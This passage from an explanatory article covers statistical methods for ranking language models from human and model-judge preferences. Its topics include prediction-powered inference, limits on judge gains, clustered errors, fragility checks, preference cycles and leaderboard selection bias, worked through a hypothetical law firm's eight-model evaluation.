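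*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* avoids this waste by simulating the largest error across all the gaps to set the margin. Its method, PP-Rank, also handles evaluations that compare some pairs more often than others, using inverse-probability weights like those of Chiang and colleagues.

The tests used real prompts, answers and model-judge scores for ten models. They included 10,000 simulated human verdicts and 30,000 prompts that only the model judge evaluated. The sampling rule mostly compared the five models with the highest current scores. PP-Rank reduced the squared error of the scores by 36%, equivalent to having 1.55 times as many human verdicts. For ten claims of moderate difficulty, such as "this model is in the bottom three", the average certification rate rose from 53% to 69%. Rank intervals narrowed less, from an average of 2.07 ranks to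 1.87.

A second experiment measured the benefit of choosing pairs well separately from the benefit of adding a model judge. 10,000 human verdicts spread evenly were enough to correctly certify the best model and exclude the other nine in 38% of trials. Focusing on models whose status was unresolved raised this to 52%, and adding the model judge raised it to 74%.

Leaving out the inverse-probability weights can severely reduce coverage. The table shows the lowest coverage among the 90% intervals for the 45 gaps between models. The standard method is prediction-powered inference without these weights.

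| Sampling rule | Model judge alone | Standard method | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the top five models | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Mostly pairs with close scores | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 0% | 86% | 87% |
| A version of Arena's 2025 rule | 0% | 17% | 88% |

The standard method does well only under the 2024 rule, which compared the ten models almost evenly. PP-Rank's guarantee, like those of other fixed plans, holds for a single analysis whose timing is set in advance.

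The gains may be smaller with real people. These tests simulated the person with a reward model, a program that scores answers. It always chose the higher-scoring answer unless the two scores were close enough to count as a tie. Real judges disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, which lowers r.

### Ranking without the Bradley-Terry model

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one score per model explains every verdict. Its method, DMLRank, lets the evaluator choose what the ranking should measure, such as each model's average win rate against all the others. DMLRank first trains a machine-learning model to predict human verdicts from features of the prompt. The model judge's prediction is another input, and training determines how much weight, if any, it gets.

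Averaging these predictions would again carry their errors into the ranking. To this average, DMLRank therefore adds the average difference between human verdicts and predictions, giving more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to receive a human verdict. It makes each prediction with a program trained on other parts of the data, so that it can't memorise the verdicts it is later tested on.

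In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, the uncorrected intervals contained the true value only 5% to 20% of the time, against a target of 95%. The corrected intervals contained it 85% to 97% of the time, with the lowest figures for Bradley-Terry scores. A version that assumed the Bradley-Terry model was more accurate than the more flexible version when the simulated preferences followed that model, but worse when they didn't. For the law firm, whose 200 comparisons per pair depend heavily on indirect evidence, the assumption may well be worth keeping.

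### Which comparisons to send to people

Frauen and colleagues also derived a rule for buying human verdicts. To minimise the total variance of the scores on a fixed budget, the probability of asking a person about a comparison should be proportional to

√(variance of the human verdict × its influence on the scores / its cost)

with a floor above zero and a cap at one. If a merger takes a lawyer four times as long to judge as a lease, the firm should send mergers to its lawyers half as often, other things being equal. A comparison on which 90% of people would agree has a verdict variance of 0.09, against 0.25 for an even split, so people should judge it 60% as often.

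In the tests, the rule reduced the squared error only slightly compared with random selection, by 8% for average win rates and 4% for Bradley-Terry scores, and the uncertainty over 50 runs was much larger than either difference. A simple calculation suggests why. If half of all comparisons had a 90% majority and the other half were evenly split, ideal selection would lower the variance by only about 6%. The firm could gain more if some of its comparisons cost much more than others.

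*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar square-root rule, based on the model judge's expected squared error. A comparison is more likely to go to a person if the model judge is likely to be wrong about it, and always goes to a person if the expected error exceeds a threshold. The rule helps most when the model judge is reliable on some prompts and poor on others. However, the evaluator has to predict where the errors will be, which is difficult before there are human verdicts to learn from.

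### Asking the model judge more than once

A model judge can give the same answer different scores, so evaluators often call it several times and average the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides a fixed number of calls among answers, giving more to those whose scores vary more. Suppose ten answers have scores with a variance of 1 and 90 have scores with a variance of 0.1. Splitting 1,000 calls evenly would leave the least certain average with a standard error of 0.32. Giving about 53 calls to each of the ten noisy answers and five to each of the others would reduce the largest standard error to 0.14.

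The evaluator doesn't know the variances beforehand, so the method estimates them as calls come in. Saha and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, its worst error is at most proportional to √(sum of the variances/number of calls). On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, the method had a much lower worst-case error than splitting the calls evenly.

Repeated calls reduce a judge's randomness but not its bias. If two calls on the same comparison correlate at 0.8, even unlimited calls would raise r only from 0.5 to 0.56, and the multiplier from 1.33 to 1.45. Asking for a probability instead of a verdict can also help. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that using the judge's probabilities consistently increased the gain.

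### A limit of about one half

Dorner and colleagues proved that when a model judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than half. They first showed that the best-weighted estimate above has the lowest possible variance among unbiased methods that use the same random sample of yes-or-no verdicts, so none of these methods can exceed the multiplier of 1/(1 − r²). They then showed that r² is at most one half for such a judge, which means the multiplier is at most two.

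To see why, consider a model that answers 95% of questions correctly and a judge that grades 95% of its answers accurately. In the best case, the judge catches all of the model's errors (5% of the answers) and wrongly rejects another 5% that are correct. Only half of the answers it rejects are really wrong, so people still have to find out how many are. Here r² is 0.47 and the multiplier is 1.9. As both accuracies approach 100%, the multiplier approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

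Measured gains were mostly below this limit. On MMLU, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. With GPT-4 judging six chatbots on MT-Bench, it sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects didn't change much. When Claude judged GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded 2 in only six of them. In newer results, PP-Rank reduced error by 30% to 36% under four sampling rules, which corresponds to multipliers of 1.4 to 1.6.

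The limit is weaker if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model it evaluates could reduce the human sample to a quarter at best. The theorem also assumes that people judge a random sample, so it doesn't rule out a larger reduction if they are given the comparisons the judge is likely to get wrong. Knowing something about the judge in advance might also get around the limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate. If the evaluator has to estimate those rates from the same human sample, the limit still applies. Reliable bounds on the rates from another source could improve on it, but bounds measured on older models may not hold for new ones.

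The theorem is less informative about pairwise comparisons between close models, because it applies only when the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model wins. C beats D in only 55% of comparisons, so the theorem doesn't cover a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time. The multiplier of 1/(1 − r²) still applies, and a judge needs about 85% agreement to double the effective sample size for an evenly matched pair.

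Disagreement among people also limits how much model judgments can help. If two lawyers agree on 75% of comparisons between evenly matched models, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.5. The best possible model judge would correctly predict the share of lawyers who prefer each answer. Its r² with a single lawyer's verdict would also be 0.5, so it could at most double the effective size of the human sample. Human verdicts can't be phased out entirely, either. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proves that if preferences are noisy and the chance of asking people about a pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep its usual precision.

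### Deciding whether a model judge is worth its cost

The firm can estimate r by having the model judge evaluate the comparisons in a human pilot. Suppose the lawyers prefer C in 55 of 100 comparisons, the model judge prefers C in 60, and both prefer C in 45. They agree on 75, because both prefer D in another 30. The correlation is

r = (0.45 − 0.55 × 0.60)/√(0.55 × 0.45 × 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.49

The firm should calculate it within each pair of models and then average the results. Pooling all the pairs would make a judge that merely rated A above H seem to predict individual verdicts.

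A hundred comparisons give only a rough estimate of r. At r = 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.67, which puts the multiplier between 1.1 and 1.8. With 400 comparisons, the multiplier's range is 1.2 to 1.5. If the firm tries ten judges on the same pilot and keeps the best, its estimated r will probably be too high. With a reasonably large human sample, overestimating r wastes money but doesn't invalidate the intervals, because the correction uses the judge's actual errors in the main evaluation.

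The cost of the extra comparisons includes generating their answers. Let H be the cost of a human verdict and M the cost of everything else in a comparison, which means two answers and a model verdict. From a result by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the best share of comparisons to send to people is

√(M/H × (1 − r²)/r²)

provided that r² exceeds M/(M + H). Otherwise, people should judge every comparison. The table shows the share for a 20-dollar human verdict, along with the saving compared with using only people for the same precision. The cheap case assumes 10 cents for two answers and 2 cents for the model verdict, and the expensive case assumes 92 cents and 8 cents.

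| r | Share sent to people, cheap answers | Saving | Share sent to people, expensive answers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 5% | 71% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 19% | 39% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 41% | 23% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 75% | 11% | 61% |

At r = 0.5, adding 56,000 judge-only comparisons to the example's 5,600 human ones would help as much as about 1,650 more human verdicts, which would cost $33,000. The judge-only comparisons would cost about $6,700 with cheap answers and $56,000 with expensive ones. In the expensive case, the firm would do better to pay its lawyers for more comparisons. When two runs of an agent cost as much as a human verdict, a model judge saves no money unless r exceeds 0.71.

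A good judge can also let an evaluator run expensive models less often. In a simulation with four models priced from 7 cents to 40 dollars per million tokens, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* used the judge's extra precision to shift comparisons towards the cheaper models. Without losing precision, this cut total cost by 53% with a perfect judge and by 14% with a judge halfway between perfect and uninformative. With an uninformative judge, the saving was 0.2%.

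## Checking and reporting a ranking built on limited data

The 38-point margin in the example accounts for chance variation in which comparisons the evaluator collected. It depends on four assumptions: the verdicts are independent, one score per model describes them, the sample is large enough for a normal approximation, and nobody selected the models or results because they looked good. The interval looks the same when an assumption fails, so the evaluator has to check each one separately. Most of the checks use data the evaluator already has.

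### Rankings that depend on a few verdicts

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, measured how few comparisons someone could remove from a dataset to change its top model. Testing every subset would take far too long, so their method uses the Bradley-Terry fit to estimate how much each comparison contributes to the gap between two models' scores. Surprising results, such as a leading model's loss to a weak one, contribute most. The method removes the most influential comparisons and refits the scores to check that the ranking changes. Every change it reports is therefore real, but it can miss others. To test a top-K list, it tries pairs with one model inside the list and one outside, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.

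| Dataset | Judge | Comparisons | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

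The two votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models in 43rd and 45th place. Without those losses, that version overtakes another version of GPT-4 and takes first place. MT-bench had the most robust ranking of these platforms, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and its 80 carefully written questions. But MT-bench also has only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would also make its ranking robust.

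This kind of fragility differs from sampling error, which comes from chance in which comparisons are collected. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of each dataset in 100 separate trials. The leader never changed on any platform except Chatbot Arena with human judges, where it stayed the same in 77% of trials. The Chatbot Arena result therefore partly reflects a near-tie, which a confidence interval would also show. Webdev Arena's leader stayed first after every random removal, although removing 18 well-chosen votes is enough to replace it.

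In the example, C has 790 wins and D has 711 against the same opponents. Removing 80 of C's wins over D, or 1.4% of all comparisons, would put D ahead. With a hundred times as many comparisons and the same win rates, the standard error of the gap would fall from 12.3 points to 1.2, but removing 1.4% of the data would still reverse the order. Removing even fewer comparisons can undo a certificate. B's lead over D exceeds the required margin by less than two points, so removing about five of B's wins over D would leave B unresolved.

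The check takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 comparisons. The evaluator should read the comparisons it identifies and exclude one only if it breaks a rule written beforehand, such as a ban on automated votes. Excluding comparisons because their results are surprising would bias the scores. If none breaks a rule, the evaluator should keep them all and publish how many removals would change the ranking.

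### Too few comparisons for the usual interval

The usual 95% interval for a win rate, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent verdicts roughly follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than they should.

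Suppose A beats H on 8 of 10 merger prompts. The usual interval runs from 55% to 105%, so it rules out an even match while including impossible win rates. If A had won all ten, the interval would have had no width at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p after n comparisons is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% coverage. For 8 wins in 10, it runs from 49% to 94%, so these comparisons do not establish that A is better. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that treats all win rates as equally likely beforehand. It covers the middle 95% of a beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of wins plus one and the number of losses plus one. Here it runs from 48% to 94%.

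The simulations spread the true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, which includes many values near the ends, where the normal approximation is worst. The approximation works much better for closely matched models, and with 200 comparisons per pair, it is unlikely to cause much error in the example. A serious error is more likely when an evaluator splits the data by prompt type or compares a strong model with a weak one.

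The Wilson formula applies to a single win rate, so it can't be used directly on a Bradley-Terry fit. To check a fit, the evaluator can repeatedly simulate verdicts from the fitted scores, refit the model to those verdicts, and count how often the new intervals contain the original scores.

### Verdicts that are not independent

Twenty verdicts from one lawyer who likes model C's style provide less information than one verdict each from twenty lawyers. Reusing a prompt causes the same problem when the prompt suits one model.

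Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for grouped data. In large samples, Miller's formula amounts to this:

1. Subtract the overall average from each verdict, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0.
2. Add up the differences within each cluster, such as all the verdicts by one lawyer.
3. Square these sums, add the squares, take the square root, and divide by the number of verdicts.

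Suppose ten lawyers each judge 20 comparisons of C and D, and prefer C in 16, 15, 14, 12, 11, 11, 10, 8, 7 and 6 of them. C wins 110 of 200, an average of 11 per lawyer. The differences from 11 are 5, 4, 3, 1, 0, 0, −1, −3, −4 and −5, and their squares sum to 102. The clustered standard error is √102/200, or 5.0 percentage points, while the ordinary formula gives 3.5. The variance is 2.06 times as large, so the 200 verdicts estimate C's win rate about as precisely as 97 independent ones would.

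This ratio of variances is the design effect. With m verdicts per cluster and a correlation of ρ between verdicts in the same cluster, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In the example, ρ is only 0.056, but m is 20. If 100 lawyers judged two comparisons each, the design effect would be 1.06, and the same 200 verdicts would be worth about 189 independent ones. Spreading the work over more judges therefore improves precision without requiring more verdicts.

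The loss can be much larger in practice. Miller reports a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. At that ratio, the questions give about as much precision as 1,040 independent ones.

The evaluator also has to cluster votes by the right unit, such as the judge. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people judged pairs of stories. In 12 of 18 comparisons, verdicts varied more between judges than between story pairs, so resampling only the pairs made the results look too certain. *WorldJen* (2026) ranked six video generators using 2,696 votes from seven people and calculated intervals by resampling single votes. Those intervals show how much the scores might vary with more votes from the same seven people, but the scores might vary more with other viewers.

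For a Bradley-Terry fit, the evaluator can estimate standard errors by resampling whole clusters of judgments. *Video2World* (2026) does this with 39 source videos, treating all judgments about one video as a cluster. Each replicate draws 39 videos with replacement, includes a video's judgments as many times as that video was drawn, and refits all ten scores. The standard error of the gap between two scores is the standard deviation of that gap across replicates, and the evaluator can use it to set the margin for certifying ranks. The procedure treats the three raters as fixed, so these standard errors leave out uncertainty from the choice of raters. That uncertainty could be large, since all three raters agreed on only 31 of 81 comparisons.

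Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew 100 mathematics problems from either 100 templates or ten. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. With ten templates, resampling whole templates gave 95% intervals with 85% coverage. With 40 programming tasks from only two code repositories, resampling repositories gave 53% coverage. Estimating ρ from earlier data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect worked better, with 93–98% coverage when each problem's score was the model's average success rate. The ten lawyers are also too few for a reliable clustered error.

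Whether to cluster by judge depends on who will use the model. If only these ten lawyers will ever use it, their tastes are part of what the firm wants to measure, and the ordinary error is appropriate as long as the prompts are independent. If the firm will give the model to 300 lawyers, the ten are a small sample of them, and clustering by judge is appropriate.

### Preference cycles

The Bradley-Terry model always produces an order, even when none is correct. Suppose a third of judges care most about accuracy, a third about clarity and a third about brevity, and rank three models as follows:

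| What the judge values | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Clarity | Y | Z | X |
| Brevity | Z | X | Y |

If two thirds of judges prefer model X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of these majorities. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although one model in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. *ELSPR* (2025) explains that a single judge can produce the same cycle by preferring whichever answer is better on two of three qualities. Judges can also produce cycles when answers are almost equally good.

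Cycles seem common when evaluators combine very different criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length as voters, and found a cycle in 51 of 57 MMLU subjects. But it searched many combinations of models and measures, and counted a subject if it found at least one cycle. Human preferences may still produce a clear winner. In a set of Chatbot Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found no consistent full order among the selected models, but GPT-4 beat each of the others.

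Noise also creates apparent cycles. If all eight models in the example were equally good, about 14 of the 56 possible groups of three would look cyclic by chance. A better test compares each pair's results with the fit. For each pair, the evaluator calculates

(actual wins − predicted wins)² / (n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of comparisons and p the predicted win rate, and adds up the results for all 28 pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the total should be around 21, and it exceeds 32.7 only 5% of the time. A large total shows that one score per model is not enough, though not necessarily that there is a cycle. To certify a cycle, the evaluator needs significant direct results for all three pairs. With 200 comparisons each and a correction for 28 pairs, this requires win rates of at least about 61%.

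If some models form a cycle, the evaluator should publish the win rates among them and leave them unordered. More comparisons would only confirm the cycle. If the cycle arises because results differ by type of prompt, ranking the models separately for each type may remove it.

### Different users behind the same ranking

A Bradley-Terry ranking can fit the data well and still serve many users badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In a second, ten equally large groups rank them in ten different orders, but every user's favourite is a, b or c.

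For every pair of models, 60% of users in each population prefer the one that comes first alphabetically. The comparisons therefore look identical, and Bradley-Terry ranks a, b and c as the top three for both populations. That list includes every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first it consists of the three models that 40% of users like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability, under which no more than 1/K of users should prefer the same excluded model to everything on a top-K list. The first population violates this standard for the top three of a, b and c, because 40% of users prefer f to all three and the limit is one third. Their method for building a more representative ranking did better than Bradley-Terry in experiments based on LMArena data. Its theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the standard. For a single top-K list,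 it limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 16/K, which is no limit at all for lists of 16 models or fewer.

To distinguish the two populations, the evaluator needs several comparisons from each judge, labelled with an anonymous identifier. These show whether the people who prefer f to a also prefer e to b, which separate verdicts cannot show, however many are collected. This conflicts with the advice to spread comparisons over as many judges as possible. A reasonable compromise is to use many judges, have each compare several different pairs, and cluster the standard errors by judge.

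If the groups are known in advance, the evaluator can rank the models separately for each one. The law firm could do this for its litigators and its deal lawyers, but splitting the example's comparisons evenly between the two groups would widen the margin from 38 points in the combined ranking to 54 in each separate one.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one with the highest score. That version is probably good, but luck probably helped raise its score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the lead-up to Llama 4's release.

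If all the variants are equally good, the highest rating among them is too high, on average, by the expected maximum of their random errors. For 27 independent errors, this is about two standard errors. A new model with 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the bias would be about 22 points.

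Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer can gain by submitting several variants of a model and publishing only the best score. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. From simulations, they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

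In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said the bias fades as new users vote. It also pointed out that the two scores for the identical models had overlapping intervals.

LMArena's estimate of 11 points for the bias from luck is plausible, because it is close to the 14 that the same calculation gives for 50 equally good variants. The much larger simulated gains seem to include real differences between variants, and choosing a better model isn't a statistical error. But the overlapping intervals don't refute the criticism, because the bias comes from picking the highest of several scores that vary by chance. Eleven points is also enough to move a model several places near the top of a crowded leaderboard. Simon Willison,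 who writes about language models, objected that in its first response the company had ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the losing scores.

How quickly the bias fades depends on which votes the leaderboard includes. If it combines 3,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 new ones, half the bias remains. Using only the new votes removes the bias at once.

Arena introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025 for models that it had tested anonymously before their release. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena keeps the label until a model has "enough fresh votes", but does not say how many. Any developer may test several variants, if Arena has capacity, and may withdraw them. Arena shares the test results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time, but the policy includes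 neither measure.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many variants could have been secretly tested before a published lead stops being significant. That number depends on how similar the variants' errors are. In the paper's scenarios, where all variants answer the same benchmark questions, 27 variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, each variant gets its own votes, so the errors are probably closer to independent and the bias from hidden testing larger. Yang and Chen also found that 391 of 394 leads between models ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard were not significant even assuming no hidden testing.

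Luck inflates the top score even if every developer submits only one model, because picking the highest score favors models that got lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks, ranked the models on them, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. Scaling the result to 500 tasks gave a correction of 0.9 points, which lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 new records on this benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

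Xu and colleagues recommend publishing this correction alongside rank intervals and the estimated probability of each rank. Their default intervals have an 80% confidence level for each model separately, so they don't limit the chance of an error anywhere in the ranking to 5%. An evaluator with a small budget can avoid the bias by using one set of comparisons to choose the winner and another to measure its score.

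### A report for the eight models

A reader needs to know what the evaluator decided before seeing the data, what the data certify, and which checks could have failed. For the example, suppose that 5,600 people each judged one comparison, and that the test of the Bradley-Terry fit gave a total of 23. The evaluator could then publish the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question, fixed in advance | Which three of the eight models are best, and which ranks could each model hold? |
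| Prompts and judges | Random sample of the requests that users send; 5,600 people, one comparison each, no ties allowed |
| Budget | 5,600 human comparisons, 200 for each of 28 pairs; no model judgments |
| Stopping rule | One analysis after all 5,600; nobody saw earlier results |
| Error rate | 5% for all rank intervals together; Bonferroni correction for 28 pairs, margin 38 Arena points |
| Rank intervals | A and B 1–3; C 1–4; D 3–6; E and F 4–6; G and H 7–8 |
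| Certified in the top three | A and B |
| Certified outside the top three | E, F, G and H |
| Unresolved | C and D; one of them has the remaining place |
| Fragility | Removing 80 chosen comparisons puts D above C; removing about five leaves B unresolved |
| Fit of one score per model | Total of 23, below the limit of 32.7 |
| Groups of users | Unknown, because each person judged only one comparison |
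| Selection | The evaluator chose the eight models before collecting data and reports all of them; private testing by developers unknown |

The evaluator should also publish the scores, the 28 win rates and, if privacy allows, the individual verdicts, so that others can repeat the checks.

To settle the remaining place, the evaluator only needs to compare C with D. If C's true lead is 35 points, 1,040 new direct comparisons have a 90% chance of certifying that lead at a 5% error rate. The chance falls to about 80% after allowing for uncertainty in the 35-point estimate. At $20 each, the comparisons would cost $20,800, about a tenth of the cost of a new round robin with 80% power after correcting for all 28 pairs.

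The new test must leave out the original 200 comparisons between C and D, because the evaluator chose this pair after seeing them. The test also adds its own 5% error rate, so the complete top three could be wrong up to 10% of the time. Testing at 1% instead would limit the total to 6% and require about 1,500 comparisons. If the true lead is only 20 points, even the 5% test needs 3,200 comparisons for 90% power. The evaluator should set the number of comparisons in advance and keep listing C and D as unresolved if the result is still inconclusive.
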